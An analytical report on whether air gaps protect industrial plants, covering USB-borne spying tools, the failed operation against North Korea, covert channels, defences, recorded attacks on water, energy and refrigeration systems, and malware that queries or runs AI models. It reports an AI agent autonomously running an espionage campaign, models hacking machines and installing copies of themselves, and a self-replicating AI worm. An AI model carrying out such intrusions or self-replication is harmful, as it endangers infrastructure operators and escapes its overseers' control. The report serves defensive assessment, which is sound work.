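In 2024 ESET described two campaigns by a spying group called GoldenJackal. The group had attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from 2019 and a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. It had built two separate toolsets for attacking air-gapped systems within five years, which ESET considered quite unusual. ESET could not tie GoldenJackal to any government, though one phrase in the code may mean that its developers speak Russian.

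In the embassy attack, the USB drive brought out a description of the isolated computer, and on its next trip it carried in programs that the attackers had chosen for that machine. ESET inferred parts of this route. It never learned how the group first got into the networks, and it assumed that another program, which it had not seen, copied stolen files onto the drive.

### Spying compared with sabotage

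ESET found that all 17 tools were for spying partly because of how it chose them. It counted only malware that communicates covertly across the gap, even if only to send data out. A program that entered an isolated plant, broke a machine and sent nothing back would not be counted. Stuxnet is among the 17, and ESET groups it with the spying tools because it also collected information about engineering projects.

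Crossing an air gap is easier for a saboteur than for a spy, because a saboteur only needs to get malware in once. A spy also has to get data out, so the drive must make a return trip, and every trip is another chance of discovery. Spying tools that manage this can therefore do more than a saboteur would need to cross the gap.

Once malware has crossed an air gap, sabotage is harder than spying. A spy can gain something from almost any computer that holds documents, but a saboteur has to reach the few machines that program or command the controllers and must already know what to do there. About half of the 17 tools could not receive orders or updates once inside, which seriously limits an attack that has to fit a particular plant but matters little for copying files.

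Embassies and industrial plants may also differ in how often people use removable drives. Embassy staff handle documents all day and constantly need to move them between computers, while a plant's control network may go for weeks without anyone plugging in a drive. GoldenJackal's success against diplomats and officials is therefore weaker evidence about industrial plants than it first appears.

Malware has thus entered isolated networks in many publicly known cases, but only Stuxnet is known to have gone on to break machinery. The reason is unclear. Governments may have wanted secrets more than damage, in which case some of those that spied could have broken machinery and chose not to. Or they may have found it too difficult.

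### The attempt on North Korea

The best-known case in which isolation kept malware out is an American operation against North Korea. According to *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (Reuters, in The Star, 2015), the United States tried to attack the country's nuclear weapons programme at about the same time as the Stuxnet attack on Natanz. One intelligence source said that Stuxnet's developers had made a related virus that would activate only on computers set to Korean. A former senior official briefed on the operation said that American agents could not access the programme's core machines because of North Korea's secrecy and the extreme isolation of its communications.

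The attackers' code does not seem to have been the obstacle. Experts told Reuters that Iran and North Korea used the same type of centrifuge and probably the same make of control software, so the attackers would have had to change little of the code. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, said Stuxnet could deal with both programmes, "but you still need to get it in." The experts may have overstated the similarity, because they spoke of P-2 centrifuges and the machines that broke at Natanz were IR-1s.

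The attackers may have got malware into North Korea but not onto the computers they were targeting. Costin Raiu of the security company Kaspersky told Reuters that software related to Stuxnet had infected a computer there in March or April 2010. Albright thought the Americans had probably tried to get in through technology suppliers in Iran, Pakistan or China.

Natanz had an air gap too, so the air gap alone does not explain why the outcome in North Korea was different. Iranians used the internet widely and dealt with companies around the world. North Koreans needed police permission to own a computer, and their country had one main internet link, through China. North Korea had therefore closed off much of the outside contact that probably let malware into Natanz. The case shows that extreme isolation can help keep malware out, but few operators could isolate themselves that much. A water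 company, for example, can't cut its suppliers and staff off from the outside world.

The evidence is thin because Reuters' story depends on three unnamed sources, one of whom knew no details, and the NSA declined to comment. IEEE Spectrum's *Stuxnet-Style Virus Failed to Infiltrate North Korea's Nuclear Program* reports that the agents "could not physically access" the computers. This is more specific than Reuters' wording, but the magazine was relaying Reuters and had no sources of its own. Failed operations also rarely become public, so one known failure and one known success aren't enough to estimate how often such operations succeed.

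Even if the malware had gotten in, it might not have achieved much. Former officials and inspectors told Reuters that North Korea probably had at least one nuclear site besides the known one, and probably also had plutonium, which can fuel a bomb without any centrifuges.

### Signals from isolated computers

Data can also cross an air gap without a drive. A running computer gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and a program can vary these to send a message to a nearby receiver. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel and his colleagues have demonstrated many such covert channels. In 2014, for instance, they sent data by radio from an isolated computer to a mobile phone, although the computer had no radio transmitter. ESET notes that the techniques vary in how much data they can carry and how hard they would be to use in an attack.

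These covert-channel experiments generally begin with the researchers' own program already on the isolated computer, so a covert channel is useful only to an attacker who has already got a program onto the machine. An eavesdropper can sometimes read the accidental emissions of a computer without malware, which is why armed forces shield rooms, but this too moves data out of the computer rather than into it.

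Signals can also travel inward. In 2015 Guri's group had two neighbouring computers exchange data in both directions by heating up and cooling down, but both ran software written for the purpose. A computer without such software would not respond to the signal. A saboteur could therefore only use a covert signal to control malware that somebody had already carried in, and would need a transmitter close by.

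Covert signals had allegedly been seen in real attacks by 2021, but ESET knew of no case that researchers had publicly analysed and confirmed. Because such signals would leave few traces, this is only weak evidence that nobody uses them, though it is stronger evidence that attackers have managed without them. ESET advises owners to deal with the methods that known malware has used, especially USB drives, before worrying about methods seen only in laboratories.

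### What each defence stops

The first defence ESET recommends is to keep e-mail off the online computers that staff use to prepare drives, or to open it in a separate virtual environment. This blocks a common way of infecting those computers, but it does not protect against an accomplice who brings in a drive prepared elsewhere.

ESET calls removing or disabling every USB port "the ultimate protection", but concedes that not every organisation can accept it. The alternative is to leave ports working only on the machines that need them and to clean every drive before anyone plugs it in. Cleaning stops malware that the scanning software recognises, so it works best against old and widely used tools. A government team can test a new tool against the same software before using it.

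Owners can also stop computers from running programs straight off a drive. That would have disrupted many of the tools in ESET's review, but not necessarily the first version of Stuxnet, which travelled in project files. Regular examination of the isolated computers can find malware that the other measures miss. This is very useful against spies who stay for years, but it may come too late to prevent sabotage.

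A one-way gateway is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, so a plant can send its readings to head office without letting anything back in by the same path. This also removes one of the most common reasons for carrying drives in and out, but updates and new equipment still have to enter somehow. Under the strict wording that Josefowitz quotes, a plant with such a link no longer has an air gap, but it may well be safer than one where staff carry drives back and forth.

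Engineers can guard against malware from suppliers by verifying the digital signatures on updates, inspecting equipment when it arrives, and requiring contractors to work on laptops that never leave the site. These checks protect against tampering with a product on its way to the plant. They are much weaker if the attacker is inside the supplier's network or can sign malware with stolen certificates, as the makers of Stuxnet did.

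Staff rules, such as a ban on private phones or an escort for every visitor, mostly prevent accidents. Someone can still break them deliberately unless a colleague is watching and understands what they are doing. An escort who isn't an engineer may not recognize that a contractor is installing malware from a laptop.

Recent official advice in the United States largely focuses on the more basic step of taking control equipment off the public internet. *This Is Not a Drill*, a 2026 comment on one such official alert by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, notes that attackers have reached air-gapped systems too. But for many operators, an air gap would be a large improvement on what they have now.

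Mandatory security rules may do more to limit the harm from attacks than to prevent them. In Christopher's survey, sites subject to such rules had about as many incidents as other sites, but only about half as many financial losses and safety effects. The rules may explain the difference, or regulated sites may have more money and staff.

### Whether the air gap is a myth

Security companies often call the air gap a myth. Xu Zou of Palo Alto Networks, quoted in Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*, complains that many organisations treat their OT as "an air-gapped island" and start defending it only when an attacker reaches the plant floor. He says 70 percent of attacks that affect OT begin earlier, where the plant's network connects to others. ISA suggests that owners consider moving away from air gaps altogether. Companies that sell network security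 benefit from this view, but it may still be right.

People who call air gaps a "myth" can mean that real ones are rarer than facility owners believe, or that even a real one gives little protection. Some of the disagreement is about which they mean. The evidence on the first claim is incomplete but suggests it is true, while the evidence on the second suggests it is false.

The FBI, CISA and NSA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* describes groups that reach control equipment through poorly secured remote-desktop connections open to the internet. An isolated plant has no such connection, so these groups would need a different method and probably more skill. Attackers also can't use compromised remote-access logins against a plant that doesn't allow remote access. Dragos reports that such logins were involved in 73 percent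 of all the incidents it has responded to.

ESET says that only advanced persistent threat groups have built tools for breaking into air-gapped networks because doing so is "much more resource-intensive" than breaking into connected ones. Nguyen (2026), in *Air-Gapped*, a paper for the SANS Institute, takes a position between the two camps. She examines where air gaps still give meaningful protection and where they fall short, and describes isolation as an objective that owners have to keep working towards rather than a condition a site simply has.

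An air gap stops most attackers but not the best-equipped ones. That protection depends on the gap remaining difficult to cross. If AI made the malware easy to write, more groups could try, but each would still have to wait for a drive, a laptop or a delivery to carry it inside.

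## Whether AI changes what malware can do when cut off from its makers

Once a drive or laptop has carried malware into an isolated plant, the people who sent it usually lose contact with it. They can't see which machines it has found, correct a mistake in the code or send new commands. Some spying tools can still receive commands on USB drives, but the makers of Stuxnet had to decide in advance what the worm would damage.

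Attackers with a connection to their target can take their time and adjust. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that attackers have spent as long as seven months inside an industrial network before striking. They need that time to learn how the industrial process works. Attackers who target an isolated plant have to get the same knowledge from people, from documents or from data that somebody carries out.

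Mistakes are also harder to recover from behind an air gap. In 2014 defenders reportedly detected a copy of Havex, malware that gathers information about industrial networks, after it accidentally set off an emergency shutdown. In late 2017 attackers had malware inside a Saudi oil and gas plant that might have let them do physical damage, but an error in their code made the safety system shut the plant down instead. Attackers with a connection can repair the code and try again, at least until the defenders lock them out, but a mistake like this would probably end an operation that had no connection.

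Attackers who will be cut off from their malware can learn nearly everything beforehand and program each step, or they can write malware that works some things out on site. Russian military hackers took the second approach with CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware behind the 2016 blackout in Kyiv. It could search the network for devices its makers had not identified in advance. But Cary and Cebul note that the hackers still had to place the search modules on the right parts of the network, and that other modules relied on information from an attack the year before.

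AI could help people prepare their malware better before they release it, or an AI model could run inside the isolated network and make decisions there.

### What the CSET study expected

In 2020, machine learning mostly meant models that developers trained for one narrow task. Cary and Cebul thought attackers would use it to rehearse attacks. They describe an experiment in which researchers built a model of a small water-treatment testbed using only data from its historian, the database that stores a plant's past sensor readings and commands. A second program tried settings on the model and found 27 combinations that made a simulated tank overflow. These attacks also worked on the real testbed, which lacked the mechanical protections that might have prevented damage in a real plant.

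If attackers could model a whole plant from its historian's data, they could practise without building a replica, which Langner thinks the makers of Stuxnet had to do. But somebody would first have to copy that data and bring it out across the air gap. The model would also contain only what the historian had recorded, so it would leave out a relief valve with no electronics.

Cary and Cebul also expected machine learning to help conceal attacks. In tests on a water plant and a gas pipeline, researchers used a trained model to produce false sensor readings that did not set off the intrusion alarm. This worked for the machinery under a single controller, though a more sensitive alarm might have prevented it. Cary and Cebul doubted that attackers could coordinate such deception across many controllers, because the extra messages between machines would look suspicious.

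They concluded that modelling a plant in this way would "make the good attackers better" but would not help less sophisticated ones. Anyone using this method would still have to steal the data, write code for obscure industrial equipment and put that code in the right place.

### Preparation since 2020

The study predates AI chatbots that write code and explain technical manuals on request. Attackers now use these chatbots widely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a suspected Chinese group that asked Gemini, Google's AI model, for help with unfamiliar kinds of systems. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports the first time Google's researchers found criminals with an exploit that the researchers believe AI helped develop for a previously unknown software flaw.

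AI agents have also carried out operations themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* calls apparently the first publicly known example of AI autonomously conducting multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. The agent needed network access to its targets, so the campaign is evidence about its skill but not about whether it could work behind an air gap.

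The prediction about who benefits has only partly held up, because less skilled attackers also gain something from AI. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, found that novices could make malicious tools, though with limited capabilities and success, while advanced users built "astonishing" ones. The study covers malicious use of AI in general, and novices may gain less in industrial attacks, which also require engineering knowledge.

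AI help before release could be especially valuable for an attack on an isolated plant, because nobody can fix the code afterwards. An AI that finds errors or overlooked cases in the code reduces the chance of a failure like the one in Saudi Arabia. But it can only check the code against what the attackers know about the plant. Cary and Cebul point out that two factories of the same company can make the same product with vastly different control systems. A language model may give accurate answers about a controller's manual and still have no information about what the engineers at one site have connected to that controller.

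Using a commercial AI service also exposes the work to the company that runs it. An Iranian state-sponsored group gave Gemini a script that contained the address of its command server and an encryption key. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, this disclosure helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. Planners of a secret operation that takes years to prepare would have more to lose from such a disclosure than ordinary criminals.

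### Malware that consults a model while it runs

Since 2025, researchers have found malware that sends questions to a language model during an attack and acts on the answers. This is the closest that known attacks have come to on-site decision-making, but the model has usually run on a computer elsewhere.

The first such program that Google Threat Intelligence Group saw in a live operation was PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian government-backed group used against Ukraine in June 2025. It contacted Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models, and had a model there write the commands for collecting documents from the infected computer. The model was a version of Qwen that its developer, Alibaba, publishes openly, so the hackers could in principle have run their own copy instead of using the online service.

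PROMPTFLUX, which Google's researchers found at about the same time, was still experimental. Its makers intended it to evade antivirus software by having Gemini regularly rewrite its code. It also tried to copy itself onto removable drives, so a later version might conceivably reach an isolated computer. But it could not contact Gemini from there, so it would have to keep using the code it arrived with.

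Later examples have the same weakness. The researchers' 2026 update covers HONESTCUE, which also obtains code from Gemini, and PROMPTSPY, which sends Gemini a description of an Android phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports on CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco Talos made public in September 2026. It chooses its next step from a fixed menu by a vote among the outputs of four commercial models. Unlike ordinary malware, it doesn't need its makers to run a command server or send it orders. Talos never saw it work against a live target, since its copy had only placeholders for the models' access keys.

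CLOSEDQUORUM could run without its makers, but it needed the internet. An air gap would cut each of these programs off from its AI, leaving at most ordinary malware with some of its functions missing.

### How much computing a model needs

Malware that relies on an AI model would need a copy of the model inside the air gap. That limits it to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model). Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so nobody else can run those models offline unless the weights leak or are stolen.

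Open-weight models are weaker than the best commercial models, but how much weaker depends on the task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could break into a vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of an AI system there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 percent, the same as GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's current generation. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 never succeeded. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found from underground discussions that local models still underperformed, and that commercial models remained the more productive choice even for people with openly malicious aims.

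The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one A100, a graphics processor (GPU) made for data centres. At the usual two bytes per weight, the model takes up 54 gigabytes. CLOSEDQUORUM, whose models run elsewhere, is a 16.4-megabyte file, over 3,000 times smaller. A control-room computer is typically an ordinary PC, often an old one, with perhaps 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory that the plant's software is already using. An A100 also does the calculations several hundred times faster than an ordinary processor. A PLC usually has at most a few megabytes of memory, thousands of times too little for the model.

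Developers can compress a model to about a quarter of its size with some loss of quality, and much smaller models run on ordinary PCs. Slow answers might not be a problem for malware that has months to work. But a smaller model makes more mistakes, and a mistake inside a plant may be impossible to undo. A heavy computing load could also slow the screens operators are watching.

AI models need less and less hardware to reach a given level of skill. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the newer model did better than an older Qwen model more than four times its size, which had 122 billion weights and succeeded in only 6 to 19 percent of attempts. Attack tools once needed little computing power, but the most capable ones may come to need more. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that the most powerful AI capabilities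 increasingly depend on large amounts of computing power. A modest model may therefore fit on a control-room computer some years before a very capable one does.

### A worm that ran its own model

One experiment showed that malware can work without an online model if the network it enters has suitable hardware. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects and devises a separate attack for each new target. According to iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*, the researchers released it on an isolated test network of 33 machines in 15 seven-day trials, and it spread to an average of 20.4 machines per trial. Infected machines too weak to run the model relied on infected machines with GPUs to run it for them.

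The worm also dealt with some errors that would have stopped ordinary malware. When a bug made copies crash on two kinds of machine on the test network, the worm removed the faulty part of its own code and tried again without human help. This was a software fault, however. The worm could not have undone a wrong command after the machine had broken, or persuaded operators to ignore an emergency shutdown.

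The test network also favoured the worm. Its machines had weaknesses common in company networks, such as reused passwords. They were Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices rather than industrial controllers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the researchers chose a deliberately vulnerable network and did not try to make the worm stealthy. It adds that dividing a network into separate parts still stops the worm from spreading. Only 44 percent of the worm's individual attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded. Failed attempts may go unnoticed among thousands of other events on an office network, but they may stand out more on a plant's control network, where traffic is usually much more regular.

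Part of the worm's success also depended on reading security advisories while it ran, which let it exploit three flaws made public after its model's training had ended. Inside an isolated plant, it could not obtain advisories published after its release. This may matter little in a plant where many older flaws remain unpatched.

The experiment therefore shows that AI-driven malware can run without an outside service, but not that it could run in a typical control room, which may have no GPU.

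### AI that the facility installs itself

A plant's owners may bring an AI system inside the air gap for their own purposes. The system would be authorized, run on suitable hardware, and probably have access to the plant's data, so many of the obstacles that keep an attacker's model out would not apply to it.

Most AI in plants today is simpler. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and eight other agencies, 2025) explains that owners typically use predictive models near the machinery and language models on the business network. For example, some modern PLCs run small models that recognise unusual readings but cannot plan an attack or write code. Many older devices lack the computing power to run AI at all.

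Rob Demain says in Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* that adoption of AI in industry is still limited, but that some organisations are piloting language-model assistants for engineers and operators. Demain runs e2e-assure, a British company that sells security services, and he gives no figures. If such assistants run on a server inside the plant, that server may be powerful enough to run an attacker's model too.

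Attackers might not need to supply their own AI model. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen the password-stealing program QUIETVAULT in real operations. It uses AI tools already installed on the infected computer to search for more secrets. QUIETVAULT steals data from software developers and sends it out over the internet, which is very different from attacking a plant. An AI assistant with access to a plant's engineering documents could be more useful to a saboteur, because those documents contain much of the process knowledge that is hard to collect from outside.

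CISA and its partners also warn that gathering a plant's data in one place to train an AI can help attackers design a more targeted attack. The CSET study similarly advises protecting the historian. Some new devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, and installing one would end the air gap. The agencies advise owners to ask vendors whether their products can run on the premises without an internet connection.

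An installed AI could also do harm without an attacker. The guidance notes that models can become less accurate as a plant changes. It also warns that language models can invent information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Where an AI controls equipment directly, the agencies want a human involved in its decisions and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI, by one-way transfer where possible, instead of giving the AI lasting access to the plant's network.

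## From controlling computers to damaging machinery

Malware inside a plant can only change data and send commands, whether it follows a fixed program or consults an AI model. Machinery breaks only if a command pushes it past a physical limit and keeps it there long enough to cause damage.

### What protects a heated tank

Suppose a dairy keeps its cleaning water at 60 degrees Celsius in a closed steel tank. A sensor sends the temperature to a PLC, which turns an electric heater on when the water is too cool and off when it is warm enough. If the heater stayed on, the water would boil and the steam could eventually burst the tank. An attacker who controls the PLC is trying to burst the tank this way.

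Many values in the PLC's memory have no effect on the heater. Some only feed a monthly report, and others belong to a second tank that the dairy scrapped years ago. Even a change to a value that does affect the heater may not last. The PLC's program decides several times a second whether the heater should be on, so if the attacker writes "on" into the memory, the program soon replaces it with "off". The attacker has to understand the program well enough to know which changes will last.

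Even then, a full tank takes a long time to boil. An operator may see the temperature rising or hear an alarm and switch the heater off at the wall. False readings, like those at Natanz, can delay this, but a cleaner could still notice that the water is scalding.

The dairy may also have a separate cut-out that removes the heater's power at 90 degrees. The attacker may be able to reprogram the cut-out if it is a second small computer on the same network, but not if it is a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks the circuit. The last protection is the relief valve, which a spring holds shut until steam pressure forces it open. Software can't stiffen the spring or make the heater produce more heat than it was built to produce.

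The relief valve keeps the tank from bursting, but it won't prevent the loss of the day's production or protect the heater, which burns out once enough water has boiled away. The valve can also jam if nobody tests it. If the engineers sized it on the assumption that only one thing would go wrong at a time, an attacker who controls several machines may be able to overwhelm it.

At Natanz, computers ran the equivalent protection. Van Dine (2017) explains in *After Stuxnet* that controllers operated the exhaust valves that released excess pressure from the centrifuges. Engineers working on what they call cyber-informed engineering have since published a database of protections against cyberattack. In *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) think many of these protections can fairly be called "unhackable". Ginter's employer, Waterfall Security Solutions, sells hardware protections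 and so has a commercial interest in this view, but software cannot alter a spring.

### From frozen screens to broken compressors

Judging from what the attackers did, attacks on other facilities seem to have required very different amounts of process knowledge. Those that required the least affected only servers and screens. In March 2026, ransomware hit the SCADA server at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), staff worked by hand for about 16 hours, and the water stayed safe. It is unclear how the ransomware got in, and so whether the plant's controls were isolated. Hackers also falsified the fuel levels shown by U.S. tank gauges that were open to the internet without a password. Officials reported no physical damage.

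Attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states over about six months of 2026, causing pressure loss and flooding, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. Kaspersky's team also mentions a burst water main in Køge, Denmark, and reports that in 2025 attackers got into waterworks in five Polish towns and in some cases changed equipment settings. Pumps and pipes are simple enough that an attacker may do damage by trial and error.

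The public record doesn't show how isolated each of these utilities was, but some water controllers were exposed to the internet. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe to be linked to Iran has been accessing such controllers at water, energy and government sites. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that the group copied the engineers' project files and falsified the data on operators' screens.

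ZionSiphon, malware written to attack Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, did no known damage. The security company Darktrace found that an error in the code for recognising a target made the malware delete itself. Darktrace thinks a working copy could have raised chlorine levels and water pressure, but the function meant to do this only added text to a file. Only the code that copied the malware onto USB drives worked, so ZionSiphon might have crossed an air gap and then done nothing. The error that caused the self-deletion is little evidence of how well the makers understood the plants. The function that only added text is better evidence that they didn't know what to do to a plant, though they may not have finished writing it.

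The attackers who struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025 were far more competent, but they too did not damage the machinery. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that they damaged the devices the grid operator uses to monitor and control the farms. The operator lost remote control, but the farms kept generating. Every site had remote-access equipment facing the internet, so none was isolated. The attack was partly automated and needed little knowledge of any one farm. CERT Polska adds that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation as well, but that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all the farms had stopped generating.

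It isn't certain how much equipment the Polish farms permanently lost. Dragos, quoted by the news site The Record, said the attackers disabled key equipment "beyond repair". Ginter and colleagues point out that CERT Polska does not say whether owners could restore the devices.

On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to erase data at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) first disclosed that the attackers had succeeded at a smaller heat and power plant that serves 50,000 people. They shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system, but the operators reacted quickly and the heating stayed on. The Record reports that the operators at first blamed a contractor's error.

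The attackers reached that plant through a private part of a mobile phone network, which companies use to link remote sites. The plant may have looked isolated because that part was private, but any device on it could contact any other, an arrangement that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland. *Hackers Cross From IT to OT Through a Private APN in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers started from an internet-facing device at a wind farm.

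The blackouts in Ukraine required knowledge of how operators run a grid. In December 2015 attackers entered electricity companies through their office networks, took over the operators' control screens and opened circuit breakers, cutting off more than 200,000 customers. They also ruined some communications devices, but the generators and transformers survived, and crews restored power within hours by closing the breakers by hand. A year later the CRASHOVERRIDE malware sent similar commands automatically and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The grid controls were not isolated in either attack. Dragos later argued that the 2016 attackers had also tried to disable protective relays so that crews would damage equipment when they restored power, but that this part had failed.

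In 2014, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency disclosed an attack on a steelworks and judged that the attackers had more detailed knowledge. They used deceptive e-mails to get into the plant's office network and from there reached the production network, so the plant was not isolated. Control components failed one after another until staff could no longer shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage. The agency never named the steelworks, and nobody outside the investigation has been able to check its judgement. The attackers may not have intended to harm the furnace.

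The attackers at the Saudi plant in 2017 used malware called Triton to target the safety system. They reached its controllers over network connections and altered their software, which required rare knowledge of one product. A physical lock on the controllers could have prevented the change, but staff had left it open. The attackers' error then shut the plant down, which interrupted production but damaged no machinery. It is unknown whether they also knew how to make the process itself dangerous once the safety system was disabled.

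An attack on an Israeli food producer in May 2026 is the clearest recent case of attackers using process knowledge. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, they got into the company's network with remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update, so the plant was not isolated. They ran no malware on the controllers. On the older of the plant's two refrigeration systems, they changed only operating values and alarm limits, and engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, they also took valves out of automatic control, and three compressors were wrecked.

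The attackers had altered the safety limits in the plant's software, but its relief valves still opened and released the carbon dioxide refrigerant into the air. Those valves relieve pressure, as on the dairy's tank, and did not protect the compressors. Repairs took most of a week, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. These details come from Profero, the security company that handled the response. It attributes the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state.

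The makers of fast16, malware with components from 2005, understood nuclear weapon design and attacked engineering simulations rather than machinery. Help Net Security, citing two security companies, reports that fast16 spread through Windows networks and falsified simulation results, but only under conditions found in work on high explosives or on the compressed core of a bomb. The engineers would have seen plausible numbers and no warning. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) rates its makers as almost as expert as Stuxnet's and infers from repeated improvements to the code that they used it in practice. Nobody has published who the victims were, whether their computers were isolated, or what they lost. A relief valve would not protect against such an attack, because the damage is in the design and not in a running machine.

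The attackers got in through a network connection in every one of these cases where their route is known. Most of what is known about damaging machinery through computers therefore comes from attackers who could explore the plant's network before acting.

### How often attacks have physical consequences

Ginter and colleagues counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Two of the colleagues, Hale and Walhof, work on ICS STRIVE, a database of industrial incidents. The group recommends the kind of hardware that Waterfall sells and predicts that attacks will increase again, so they deserve credit for leading with the decline.

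The count of 57 includes any deliberate, publicly known attack that interrupted industry or transport, whether or not it damaged machinery, and even if it affected only office computers. The costliest was an attack on Jaguar Land Rover, whose British factories stood idle for over a month after what appears to have been ransomware. In another, a container ship ran aground because somebody had jammed its satellite navigation. In earlier years, attackers compromised OT in about 30 percent of incidents. The same share of 57 would be about 17, but nobody can check this for 2025 because 65 percent of the public accounts give too little detail.

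Dale Peterson, an industrial security consultant, attributes 23 of the report's attacks to ransomware, 11 to hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, and three to states in *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (Peterson, 2026). The other 20 have no clear culprit, though Ginter and colleagues believe most of them were ransomware too. They also write that attacks by states and hacktivists combined doubled from seven to 14. Peterson replies that attacks by states fell from six to three while those by hacktivists rose from one to 11, and that percentages aren't useful with numbers this small.

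The true total is certainly higher. Ginter and colleagues left out the attack on the Polish wind and solar farms because the power stayed on. They could not have included the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant, where a turbine stopped, because CERT Polska disclosed it more than four months after they published. If investigators had accepted the operators' first explanation, the attack on the heat plant would have been recorded as a contractor's mistake.

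Wartime claims are even harder to check. In March 2026 the head of Israel's cyber directorate said Iran had not disrupted any critical infrastructure in Israel, and Iran's energy minister said a cyberattack had damaged water and electricity facilities in Iran, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

Kaspersky's team, which counts differently, lists 163 incidents that victims at industrial organisations confirmed in the second quarter of 2026. It describes five cases, some from 2025, as attacks on control systems. In one, a student in Taiwan used radio equipment to stop four high-speed trains for 48 minutes. Another was an attempt on a Swedish heat plant, and a minister credited the plant's built-in protection for its failure. Kaspersky also sells industrial security, but both counts suggest that physical damage through control systems makes up a small share of incidents.

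Contact with controllers is much more common than damage to machinery. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks saw more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses, Help Net Security reports. All the attempts to change data came from a single machine, and Kaspersky's team notes that the published research did not assess the effects of those attempts.

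### Whether attackers lack the know-how

Kaspersky's researchers largely blame poor workmanship for the weak results. They call many current attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy" and were surprised by how well the attackers at the food plant understood refrigeration. Help Net Security concludes more generally that process knowledge is "the scarce ingredient". It argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing which command will destroy a compressor takes industry experience.

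The attack on the food plant supports this view. The attackers controlled both refrigeration systems, but the company lost only a night's work when they changed numbers on the older one and lost three compressors when they made a well-chosen change on the newer one. Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason so few attackers break machinery, though. Criminals who get into a factory usually want to be paid, and Paddy Harrington, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, says that hurting people is bad for their business.

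States may know more than they reveal. Ginter and colleagues argue that a government team will use the cheapest method that achieves its aim, so judging it by past attacks would underestimate what it could do. The Polish case could be an example. Before trying to erase the large heat plant's data, the attackers spent months inside its network and were particularly interested in its industrial control systems. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* attributes the December attacks, with moderate confidence, to the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. If that is right, a group that had once cut power to part of Kyiv chose a cruder method nine years later. The attribution is disputed, however. The Record reports that Russia's Federal Security Service was formally blamed in July 2026, whereas the Kyiv malware came from military hackers.

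The knowledge is also scarcer for some plants than for others. Carbon dioxide refrigeration is an established technology that many engineers understand, so an attacker could hire one of them or study the subject. The layout of a secret enrichment plant is not in any textbook, so neither a hired engineer nor an AI system trained on public manuals would know it.

Dragos believes attackers are already gathering the information they lack. In its 2026 annual report, which TechTarget summarises, the company writes that several groups working for different countries are now mapping control loops, after previously only looking around. They have used engineers' workstations and copied configuration files and alarm data. Dragos calls this "the removal of the last practical barrier" to physical damage by intruders already inside, and infers that the groups' superiors have told them to prepare to act.

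The observations are probably sound, since Dragos investigates such intrusions, but the conclusion is too strong. Configuration files would show an attacker how the dairy's PLC controls the heater and when the alarm sounds. They might not include the relief valve, and they can't show whether it works. Dragos also sells protection against these groups, and it can observe what they copy much more easily than what they have been told to do with it.

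### How large the harm could be

The equipment losses outside Natanz have been local, including three compressors, a damaged blast furnace and an unknown number of control devices in Poland. Attackers could cause larger losses without any skill in breaking machines. Ginter and colleagues point out that many plants run on discontinued controllers and keep only a few spares. If attackers permanently disabled most of a plant's controllers at once, engineers would have to redesign and test its control system around new models, which could take weeks or months.

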